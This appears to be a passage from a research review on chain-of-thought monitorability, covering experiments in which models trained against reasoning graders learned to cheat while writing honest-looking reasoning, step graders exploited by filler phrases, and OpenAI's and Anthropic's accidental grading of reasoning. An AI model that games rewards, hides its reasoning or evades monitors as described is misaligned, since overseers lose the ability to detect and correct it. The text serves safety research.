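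A finding of no measurable change can mean that the reasoning did not affect the grader's scores. A developer can check this by scoring the same transcripts with and without the chain of thought and comparing the rewards. The finding can also mean that the effect was too small or too specific to detect. After OpenAI accidentally scored the reasoning of some of its models, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

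Redwood Research describes one such effect in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the scored transcripts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model could learn to drop these remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning or its general monitorability score. Even if the model still made them at the same rate, a reader would need about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one, so finding none in a few hundred is little evidence that anything has changed.

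Redwood Research suggests reporting how much access to the reasoning changes the grader's rewards, relative to how much the rewards vary anyway. This would show how strong the pressure was, but not whether it was enough to remove a rare remark. To find that out, the developer would have to repeat the training with the reasoning hidden from the grader and compare how often the two models write the remark.

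## What have experiments found when reasoning text is scored in training?

According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can keep misbehaving but stop revealing it in the text. In other experiments, models rewarded for looking honest, or for writing steps that looked correct, often learned to satisfy the grader without behaving or solving problems any better. But some models rewarded for letting a reader predict their behaviour became easier to read.

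### The same tasks with and without a grader

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter language models on tasks where cheating could earn a reward. In a programming task, the model's code had to pass two tests that the model could see, and the researchers held back another test to check whether the code worked in general. In a mathematics task, the checking program accepted either the right answer or any negative number. In a translation task, the model restated theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and earned a reward if the statement compiled, even if it had nothing to do with the theorem.

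The researchers made the cheats easy for the models to discover in two of the tasks. They fine-tuned the programming model on a few examples of code written to fool the tests, and their prompts for the mathematics task hinted at negative answers. They then compared training on the task reward alone with adding a reward from a grader, another 7-billion-parameter model. The grader received the prompt and the chain of thought but not the answer, and it gave a higher reward when it judged that the model was not cheating. They ran each version three times, for 1,000 to 2,000 training steps depending on the task.

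In the programming task, the grader seemed to work for about 400 steps, and cheating became rarer. Then the model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked honest, and cheating returned. In the other two tasks, cheating still spread, but more slowly than without the grader. The grader's verdicts also became less accurate. In those two tasks, they had already become less accurate under the task reward alone, so the grader sped up an existing decline.

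One of the mathematics questions asks how much of a melting snowball remains, and the correct answer is 1/5. A model trained with the grader wrote a plausible argument that half the snowball would be left, then answered −50. The grader classified the attempt as genuine, although the argument gave no basis for a negative number, which the model could produce without any reasoning.

Accuracy is hard to interpret here because it depends on how often the model cheats. A reader that ignores the text and calls every attempt honest is right 90% of the time if the model cheats in 10% of attempts, but only 20% of the time if it cheats in 80%. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore just reflect more cheating. Anwar and colleagues also estimated how much the chain of thought reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt reveals. This estimate fell further with the grader than without it in all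 three tasks, which is better evidence that the text itself became less informative.

### A score for monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, chose a measure that does not depend on how common the behaviour is:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attempts with the behaviour that the reader flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of attempts without it that the reader leaves unflagged. A reader that calls every attempt honest has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1, so its score, TPR × TNR, is 0 however rare cheating is. A reader that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of attempt scores about 0.98.

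Guan and colleagues at OpenAI apply the score in three types of evaluation. Outcome-property evaluations are the simplest because the researchers can check the behaviour directly. For example, they give the model a programming task that is impossible as stated. If the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the reader has to find evidence of this in its reasoning.

For process evaluations, experts list the valid routes to the answer of a mathematics or physics problem, and the reader looks for one of them in the reasoning behind each correct answer. Wrong answers aren't reliable negatives, because a model can take a valid route and still make an arithmetic mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1, so the score doesn't penalise a reader that finds a valid route where there is none. They test for this error separately, with examples they wrote by hand.

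In an intervention evaluation, the change might be a hint added to a question with four options. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or about 71%, but nobody can tell which ones. The reader gets a TPR of 100% if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. If it flags a smaller share, its TPR is that share divided by 71%.

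This rule can be too generous. Suppose the model follows the hint in 80% of attempts and guesses in the rest. It then picks the hinted option 85 times in 100 (80 + 20 × 0.25), and the hint causes 80 of those answers. A reader that flags 61 of those 80 gets a full TPR although it missed 19.

Readers with the same score can also differ in ways that matter in practice. A reader that catches every case of cheating but flags half the honest attempts scores 0.5, and so does one that catches half the cheating and never raises a false alarm. When a behaviour becomes very rare, the score can be mostly noise. Guan and colleagues suspect this happened in a test of deliberate underperformance, where the score fell as the behaviour almost disappeared. The score also depends on who reads the text, so an informative chain of thought in French would score badly with a reader who knows no French. OpenAI adds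 that each evaluation covers one aspect of reasoning, and that models may recognise some of the tests as tests.

Guan and colleagues deliberately damaged monitorability in training to test whether their evaluations could detect it. They modified the reward in a standard reinforcement learning set-up with a broad range of tasks, using models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They rewarded one model for reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because it wrote much less. But monitorability kept falling after the length had stabilised, and some chains of thought consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel".

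Another model lost reward if its reasoning mentioned any of three topics, one of which was reward hacking. Its monitorability did not fall overall, and only one of the 13 evaluations, which used impossible programming tasks, showed a small decline. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect. They did not systematically vary the set-up, and they make no strong claims from the two runs.

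### Step graders under pressure

A model can exploit a grader's mistakes even when the grader is meant to reward good mathematics, not to penalise candour. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example in which a step grader awarded 0.973 to a line requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Such errors do limited damage when developers use a grader only to choose among finished solutions, because the model has not been trained to produce text that triggers them. Reinforcement learning, however, makes high-scoring text more common, including text that scores well by mistake.

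Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition problems, using only a learned step grader's scores as the reward. With a grader called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a grader from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen grader checks for incorrect steps, and that sentence contains none.

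To see what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Skywork's average score for the model's solutions to held-out problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the trained model's solutions were rephrased. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The researchers had also rephrased ordinary solutions and scored them with a larger Skywork grader, whose scores fell by only 0.02 on average. Testing a grader on ordinary text can thus miss stylistic features that raise its scores and that training reinforces.

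Tiwari and colleagues' result shows that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without the model getting better at mathematics. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, and they report no comparison run that rewarded right answers, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have learned from a different reward.

Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure in their work on rewarding progress. When they rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success after that step, rather than for how much the step changed that chance, the model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This line made no progress toward a solution, but it earned a reward because the prover still had some chance of solving the problem.

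In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed a collapse in training to adding up the scores of individual reasoning steps. They trained a grader on the human step labels from OpenAI's earlier study, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The grader had given high scores to planning steps and low scores to faulty solution steps, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

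To fix this, they value a solution by its lowest-scoring step. For the pencil transcript with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum is 0.2. Padding the transcript with a harmless sentence that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 2.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run.

| Training reward | All five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
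|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores only, by worst step | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, plus right answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Scoring the reasoning clearly improved performance in mathematics, and the runs with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as the run rewarded only for correct answers. The evidence that the combined reward is best is weaker, because almost all of its lead comes from one competition set, AMC23, though it also came first on two other base models.

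Scoring each solution by its lowest step score delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the step reward of the model trained on step scores alone rose while its accuracy fell sharply. It had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. A polite phrase contains no bad step, and neither did the sentence that got a high score from the Qwen grader, which also scored solutions by their worst step. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

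Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative graders, which are language models that write out their verdicts, would do better. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that exploited such graders within 50 to 100 training steps. After attempting the assigned problem, the model appended another problem it had already solved, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. The remedy was a rule that a response must contain exactly one answer and nothing after it. In a version where the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model also kept adding reasoning steps as training went on.

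*PRPO* (2026) argues that taking the minimum discards most of the information in the step scores, and proposes aligning them with the outcome reward instead. Like the correct answers that Cheng and colleagues added, the outcome reward checks the step grader against something it can't corrupt. This can protect accuracy, but it is less help to someone who reads the text as evidence.

### Rewards for informative reasoning

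Anwar and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between the text and the answer directly. Their model writes 16 attempts at each problem. For an attempt with chain of thought c_i and answer y_i, they calculate

Î_i = log π(y_i | x, c_i) − log( (1/16) · Σ_k π(y_i | x, c_k) )

The first term depends on how probable the answer is after its own chain of thought, and the second on how probable it is, on average, after all 16 chains of thought. If the answer 24 has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average, Î is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model answers −50 regardless of its reasoning, the two terms are equal and Î is zero. The researchers divide Î by the length of the answer, scale it, cap it and add it to the reward, without anyone having to label which attempts cheated.

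The researchers added this reward to the runs that already had a grader. In the programming task, the model gradually stopped cheating. In the mathematics task, cheating never became established, and in the Lean task it became much less common but did not disappear. The grader's accuracy also stayed higher than without the reward, though the difference was less clear in the Lean task.

The formula doesn't single out the information that a safety researcher wants. If h records whether the model cheated, then

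I(y; c | x) = I(h; c | x) + I(y; c | h, x)

The left side is how much the chain of thought reveals about the answer. The terms on the right split this into what it reveals about cheating and what it reveals about the rest of the answer. Training could raise the total by increasing only the last term. Anwar and colleagues also considered that a model might copy its answer into the reasoning in advance, but did not see this happen.

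The same reward can restore reasoning that other training has degraded. Anwar and colleagues first trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write less while answering hard science questions. They then trained it with the reward for informative reasoning and a penalty for changing how it answers. Another model rated the text's "coverage", meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

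| Model | Accuracy | Median length in tokens | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 886 | 0.89 |
| After training for brevity | 46% | 256 | 0.74 |
| Restored, strong penalty | 47% | 341 | 0.81 |
| Restored, weak penalty | 46% | 598 | 0.86 |

The restored text contained more of what a reader needs, but it was longer. A high coverage rating does not prove that the model used the reasoning, because the rater judges only the text.

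Anwar and colleagues also took a programming model that had learned to cheat the grader and continued training it without the task reward or the grader. The reader's accuracy recovered to about 79%, the level before any reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original rate. In another test, they started with a customer-support model that denied a product defect in 75.7% of attempts and kept its reasons out of its chain of thought. After training for informative reasoning, the model disclosed the defect every time, and the reader's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%. But because the model no longer lied, a reader that always answered "honest" would also have been right every time, so the test doesn't show that a reader could catch the model if it lied again.

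Changes in behaviour complicate these results more generally. With Qwen3-32B, the share of chains of thought that mentioned being in a test rose from 11.8% to 28.1% under the strongest penalty for changed answers, but fell to 7.2% under the weakest. Compliance with harmful requests fell under both penalties, from 34.2% to 11.5% and 5.3% respectively. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the training brought out thoughts the model already had or changed how it behaves.

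Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared a model's chain of thought with its behaviour in a second situation. They asked the model the same question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A second model was given the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicted what the first model would say without the cue. A chain of thought counted as faithful if the prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured the faithful versions and discouraged the others.

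The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on 1,000 questions and tested it on 2,000 more. The simulator became about 35 points better at detecting the influence of cues, on a 100-point scale based on the square root of g-mean². Explaining the test to the model in a prompt, or asking it to reason for longer, helped less. The reward penalized the model only for text that misled the simulator about the professor's influence, not for following the professor, so admitting the influence did not lower the reward.

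The training had a narrower effect than the headline figure might suggest. Predictions improved by only 2 points on a broad range of related questions without inserted cues. The gain did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence, and much of that learning came from text rewritten for the purpose.

Developers can also leave the wording unscored. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) rewards only a checkable result and restructures training so that shortcuts have to pass through the chain of thought. It reports that this makes shortcuts more visible than they are under ordinary reinforcement learning.

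### Why the results differ

The strength of the pressure depends on how often the wording changes the reward, by how much and for how long. Every mathematics problem that Anwar and colleagues used offered the same cheat, so their grader often had something to penalise, while the topics in OpenAI's narrow run seldom came up. A short run that finds no harm is weak evidence about a long one. If the programming experiment had stopped at step 400, it would have shown a grader reducing cheating, and if Cheng and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen a step grader working well on its own.

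In most of these experiments, the model also had little need to write the revealing part down. It could give a negative number or defer to a professor without any written working. Even on hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B could learn to write 71% fewer tokens at the median without losing accuracy. These results therefore apply mostly to text a model can omit with little loss in performance. They are weak evidence about cheating that requires a long written calculation.

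A better grader helps with some of the failures. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 with the small Skywork grader, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 with the larger one. But even a more capable grader could not have detected the −50 in reasoning that did not contain it.

Anwar and colleagues got a different result with the same 7-billion-parameter reader by also rewarding the model when the reader's verdict was correct. An attempt that cheated and fooled the reader then lost reward, and the reader stayed accurate in the programming and mathematics tasks. The standard for checking verdicts may therefore matter more than the reader's skill. But to give this reward, the developer must know which attempts cheated, and could use that knowledge to penalise cheating directly. Hase and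 Potts need less information because they only compare answers with and without a cue, but they have to choose the cue in advance.

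## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic scored reasoning by accident?

In the experiments so far, researchers scored reasoning on purpose, mostly in models small enough to train several times. OpenAI and Anthropic have also done it by mistake, while training models they later released. These accidents show what can happen at full scale, but they are hard to learn from because it is expensive to retrain a large model just to see what a mistake did.

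### OpenAI's graders

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models it used as graders in recent training runs had read the chains of thought of the models being trained. OpenAI found the error after it built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it on past runs. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that read the chain of thought scored 1.5% of the attempts.

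A grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily use it. If it is instructed only to check whether a program works, the reasoning might not affect its score. OpenAI therefore compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no more visible effect than a small change in the prompt.

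OpenAI then checked the models themselves and found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also reran the training and found that the score was unaffected. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 Thinking because OpenAI did not rerun its training, and some other part of training could have raised the score while the grading lowered it.

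OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. Redwood's reviewer would normally worry more about deploying a model after learning that its developer had trained on the chain of thought. The reviewer personally estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of that extra worry, because a large and easily measured effect had been quite possible before the investigation and OpenAI's two checks made it unlikely. The checks are much less informative about small effects.

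In the comparison of graders, for example, two graders with different prompts might disagree on about 3% of transcripts even if access to the reasoning had no effect. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts, that would be 30 disagreements on average, and chance could easily produce anything from 20 to 40. If access to the reasoning caused disagreement on another 1% of transcripts, the expected number would be about 40, which is still within that range. A larger sample would reduce the role of chance, but the result would still depend on which prompts the researchers chose to compare. The reviewer also thinks an effect of about 0.1% remains quite possible even if the evidence rules out one of 1%.

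### 1.5 in 100,000

Whether a small effect matters depends on where it occurs. In one scenario from the review, the reasoning changes the grader's score in only 1% of cases, by one point on a ten-point scale. Redwood Research expects that the monitorability score would probably show any serious damage from such scattered pressure.

The review's other scenario, in which the graders penalise only the 0.1% of scored attempts that mention a goal of gaining power, would be harder to detect. As a share of all the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, that is

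0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high and would be right only if the remark appeared in 1% of the scored attempts.

Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect the loss of this remark. The graders with and without access would disagree about only 0.1% of transcripts, far too few to notice, and the monitorability score might not change.

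So small a share may seem harmless, but what the model learns depends on how many penalised attempts it sees, not only on their share. A simple model of learning, with invented figures, makes this concrete. Suppose each penalty for the remark makes the remark 0.2% less likely than it was. An attempt contains the remark with probability p, so each scored attempt lowers p by 0.002 · p² on average. If p₀ is the starting probability and n is the number of attempts the affected graders have scored, the remark's probability is approximately given by

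1/p = 1/p₀ + 0.002 · n

The decline slows as the remark becomes rarer, because there are fewer remarks left to penalise. The table starts from a probability of 1 in 1,000 and keeps the affected share of the run at 1.5%.

| Attempts in the whole run | Attempts scored by affected graders | Probability of the remark afterwards | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,000 | 1 in 1,030 | 3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 million | 1 in 4,000 | 75% |
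| 1 billion | 15 million | 1 in 31,000 | 97% |

With the same share of attempts affected, the remark is almost unchanged in the smallest run and nearly gone in the largest. Real training would not follow the formula exactly. For example, a single attempt may count for less if developers combine more attempts in each update.

OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. Redwood Research calls the run's size the most important fact missing from the disclosure. It guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.1% of the affected 1.5% would be 150 million tokens. It thinks even this could plausibly be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. But that comparison uses the misprinted fraction, so in this scenario any margin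 is ten times smaller than the review suggests.

OpenAI ran experiments on scale, putting various amounts of pressure on the chain of thought, and found that the properties it measured did not change. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But other properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with a property more like a rare remark about a model's aims.

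The review tentatively estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed remarks about power-seeking or something similarly concerning. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the detailed scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts, or had other models read them, to know that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not make such remarks even once in a thousand attempts. The grading could still have suppressed less alarming remarks without anyone noticing.

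If the model had learned to omit the remark, a monitor would probably still catch it planning a harmful action, because it would reason about its actions as openly as before. But researchers would lose evidence that the model had such a goal. Redwood Research therefore thinks the omission would do less damage to efforts to catch harmful actions than to efforts to find out whether a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Later models could also learn to omit such remarks, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

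Whether OpenAI's case is convincing depends partly on how much the reader trusts the company. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions after seeing the first version of the review, but it still made some claims without publishing the evidence. Readers who assume that the missing evidence supports OpenAI will find the case reasonable, but Redwood Research calls it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect that OpenAI reported only what suited it.

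### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had already found similar problems in its own training. In the first known case, the company exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal. Anthropic (2025) submitted a pilot report on that model's sabotage risk to METR for outside review. Redwood Research attributes the exposure to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid training on the chain of thought, and credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the confusion. If that account is right, the problem arose because nobody had properly decided the question, rather than because of faulty code.

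A technical error later exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples. These samples were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research says this makes it more plausible that they influenced the model's behaviour despite being so few. Redwood also argues that after finding this error, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent another.

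A larger error went unnoticed while several models were trained. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people are expected to prefer them.

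The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview. Newer figures in Anthropic's August risk report suggest that the share for Opus 4.6 was much lower (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
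| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures include only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%. Anthropic admits that it previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more. thezvi therefore treats the percentages as lower bounds.

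In April Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets. One relevant evaluation, SHADE-Arena, tests whether a model can carry out a secret second task alongside an ordinary one without being caught. Previous models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic interpreted this as a modest but notable increase in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning.

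Anthropic had apparently reached a firmer view by August. According to thezvi's summary of the later report, the company believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, citing SHADE-Arena, but saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. This is a more serious finding than OpenAI's. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and greater capability alone could help a model hide information. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a version whose reasoning had stayed hidden from the reward code.

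The April risk assessment did not depend much on the chain of thought being candid. Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning. It claimed only that if a piece of information does not appear in Mythos Preview's chain of thought, the model is probably not reasoning about it in many successive steps. The model could handle much longer mathematics problems with a chain of thought than without one. It also solved problems equally well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so at least in mathematics, it was not using the exact wording as a code.

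These results concern reasoning the model needs. Scoring is likely to remove candid remarks the model does not need first, and the results would be the same if training had taught Mythos Preview to drop them. Anthropic's weaker claim could still be true in that case.

The company also disclosed a second exception to its policy of not training against the chain of thought. Before using some transcripts from earlier models as examples for a new model to imitate, it ran them through filters that had access to the reasoning. A filter doesn't lower a reward, but if it discards transcripts that contain a certain remark, the new model trains on fewer examples of that remark. Anthropic adds that it had trained those earlier models partly on the transcripts of still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

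When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's incidents, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave, and some of its staff had reportedly worked hard to protect the reasoning. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been reading the chains of thought, which had not been apparent from the models' candid transcripts.

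### Changing only the reasoning

A developer can look for the error directly. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic had many teams building training tasks, that any of them could have passed the chain of thought to the reward code by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function or reward model receives. If 8% of them include reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is

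1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

Someone who read 100 random samples would have about a 78% chance of finding an error that affected 1.5% of samples, as OpenAI's did. For an error that affected 0.01%, the chance would be only 1%, and the reader would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling each kind of task separately would help, since an error confined to a few tasks is more common in those tasks than in the whole run.

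The second test that Redwood Research proposes can run automatically. A program takes random transcripts, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward function on both versions. If the reward changes, the reasoning meets the formal definition of being graded, R(x, c, y) ≠ R(x, c′, y). The tester does not need to know what the developer intended or what instructions the grader received.

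This procedure separates exposure from grading. Reward code may receive the reasoning without using it, so more episodes may be exposed than graded. Anthropic's percentages count exposed episodes, so for the leaks it has found, they are an upper limit on how often the wording of the reasoning could have changed the reward.

The result also depends on which changes the tester makes. Suppose a program is meant to check the answer to the pencil problem but searches the whole transcript for the number 24. It passes an attempt that calculates 24 in its reasoning and then answers 30. Rewording the sentence about Mara's friends doesn't change the reward, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the reasoning isn't graded. If the tester instead deletes 24 from the reasoning, the attempt fails, which shows that the reasoning is graded. Training with this program would reward a model for listing many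 possible numbers in its reasoning, which has nothing to do with candour.

Graders that are language models add another difficulty, since they can give the same text different scores on different occasions. The tester has to score the unchanged version repeatedly to see how much the scores vary, and then look for differences too large to be explained by this variation. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. With 800 transcripts, each scored once in both versions, the standard error of the average difference is

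√2 / √800 = 0.05

An average shift of 0.1 points would be twice the standard error, which is barely detectable. Detecting a shift of 0.01 points would take 80,000 transcripts. The average shift can also be zero even when the changed text is being graded, if gains in some transcripts cancel losses in others, so the tester should look at the individual differences too.

Random changes would be a poor test for the power-seeking scenario because only one transcript in 1,000 contains the remark. A tester who reworded 1,000 transcripts would alter it about once. Adding the remark to every transcript would reveal a consistent penalty much sooner, but the tester would have to think of the remark first, and a grader might mark the text down simply because the addition looked out of place. A changed reward proves that the reasoning is graded. The definition covers every possible pair of texts, so finding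 no change in the pairs tested doesn't rule out grading.

Redwood Research offers a rule of thumb for estimating how much pressure the reward put on the model's reasoning. If the part of the reward that depends on the reasoning has 1/10,000 the standard deviation of the whole reward, then training on N attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation. A run of 100 million attempts would then be equivalent to 10,000 attempts scored entirely on their reasoning. The rule follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small updates. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it but suspects that the leading developers know much more.

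Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the error in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a couple of weeks of work would have produced a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before Anthropic used them. OpenAI now has its automatic detector. But preventing these accidents may not be enough to keep reasoning monitorable. In its review of OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research warns against focusing on them too heavily. It thinks it very plausible that rewards on answers, and training on the transcripts of earlier models, affect the reasoning more than a tiny amount of accidental grading does.

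## Does leaving the reasoning unscored keep it from becoming an output?

Even if a developer hides the chain of thought from every grader, training can still change it, because the same model writes the reasoning and the answers. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak lists such indirect effects of optimisation as a threat to monitorability, separate from direct pressure on the text. Hiding the reasoning removes the incentive that led Anwar and colleagues' models to write honest-looking text before cheating, but training on answers and on earlier models' transcripts can still affect a model's reasoning.

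### From the answer back to the reasoning

OpenAI researchers found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can obfuscate that reasoning, and proposed training only against monitors that read the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that this can still obfuscate the reasoning. One cause is that safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding those answers also reinforces the reasoning. The other is that a model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise this to its reasoning.

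The mathematics of training explains both. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt with advantage A changes the model's weights in proportion to

A · ( ∇log π(c|x) + ∇log π(y|x, c) )

Following the first gradient makes the chain of thought c more probable, and following the second makes the answer y more probable after c. The same A multiplies both, even if it comes from a grader that read only the answer.

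In another version of the example, the programming model can still copy from a file of expected outputs, but the grader reads only the program and the final message to the user. The grader subtracts 0.6 (again an invented figure) from the reward if the message discloses the shortcut.

| Reasoning before the answer | Chance of passing | Chance that the message admits the shortcut | Average reward |
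|---|---|---|---|
| States the shortcut | 90% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Leaves it out | 90% | 10% | 0.84 |

Even though the reasoning is ungraded, training still favours reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut by 0.30, because the message that follows is less likely to admit it. If the model admitted the shortcut in 10% of its messages after either kind of reasoning, both kinds would earn 0.84 and training would favour neither. The reward therefore affects the reasoning through the reasoning's influence on the message, and that influence is also what makes the reasoning worth reading.

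Generalisation doesn't need that influence. The model uses one set of weights for all its text, so an update that changes its answers can also change its reasoning. If η is the size of the update, the part that trains the answer changes the probability of some chain of thought c′ by roughly

Δ log π(c′|x) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log π(c′|x), ∇log π(y|x, c)⟩

The angle brackets measure how much the two gradients point in the same direction. Suppose training teaches the model not to mention the answer key in its worked solutions. If the model has a single habit of not mentioning answer keys, the gradients will overlap and it will stop mentioning the key in its reasoning too. If it has separate habits for reasoning and for solutions, the overlap will be close to zero.

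*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also introduces two mitigations. Compared with regular training, they achieve a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that neither gets worse and at least one gets better. The loss of monitorability is therefore not inevitable when outputs are supervised. The paper shows that output supervision can obfuscate reasoning, but not that it usually does, or how large the effect would be in a large commercial training run.

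### Thinking in the answer

Leaving the reasoning unscored protects it even less if the model does not keep its reasoning and answer apart. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the chain of thought. He suspects the main cause is that the models don't strongly distinguish the field for thinking from the field for output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. He thinks the accidental exposure of reasoning to reward code mattered less.

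When a model does some of its reasoning in its answer, a grader that reads only the output also reads that reasoning. If the model works through the pencil problem in its answer, a grader that prefers tidy solutions will mark down a false start there. The model learns to write tidier working, and little in training stops it from doing the same in the thinking field. This is Greenblatt's current guess. Comparing two companies' models can't isolate the cause, because the companies train their models differently in many other ways.

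### Reasoning inherited from earlier models

Developers also train models to imitate existing transcripts, a method called supervised fine-tuning. When the transcripts include reasoning, training minimises

−log π(c|x) − log π(y|x, c)

The first term is small when the model is likely to reproduce the example's chain of thought. Training therefore targets the wording of the reasoning directly, even though there is no grader or reward.

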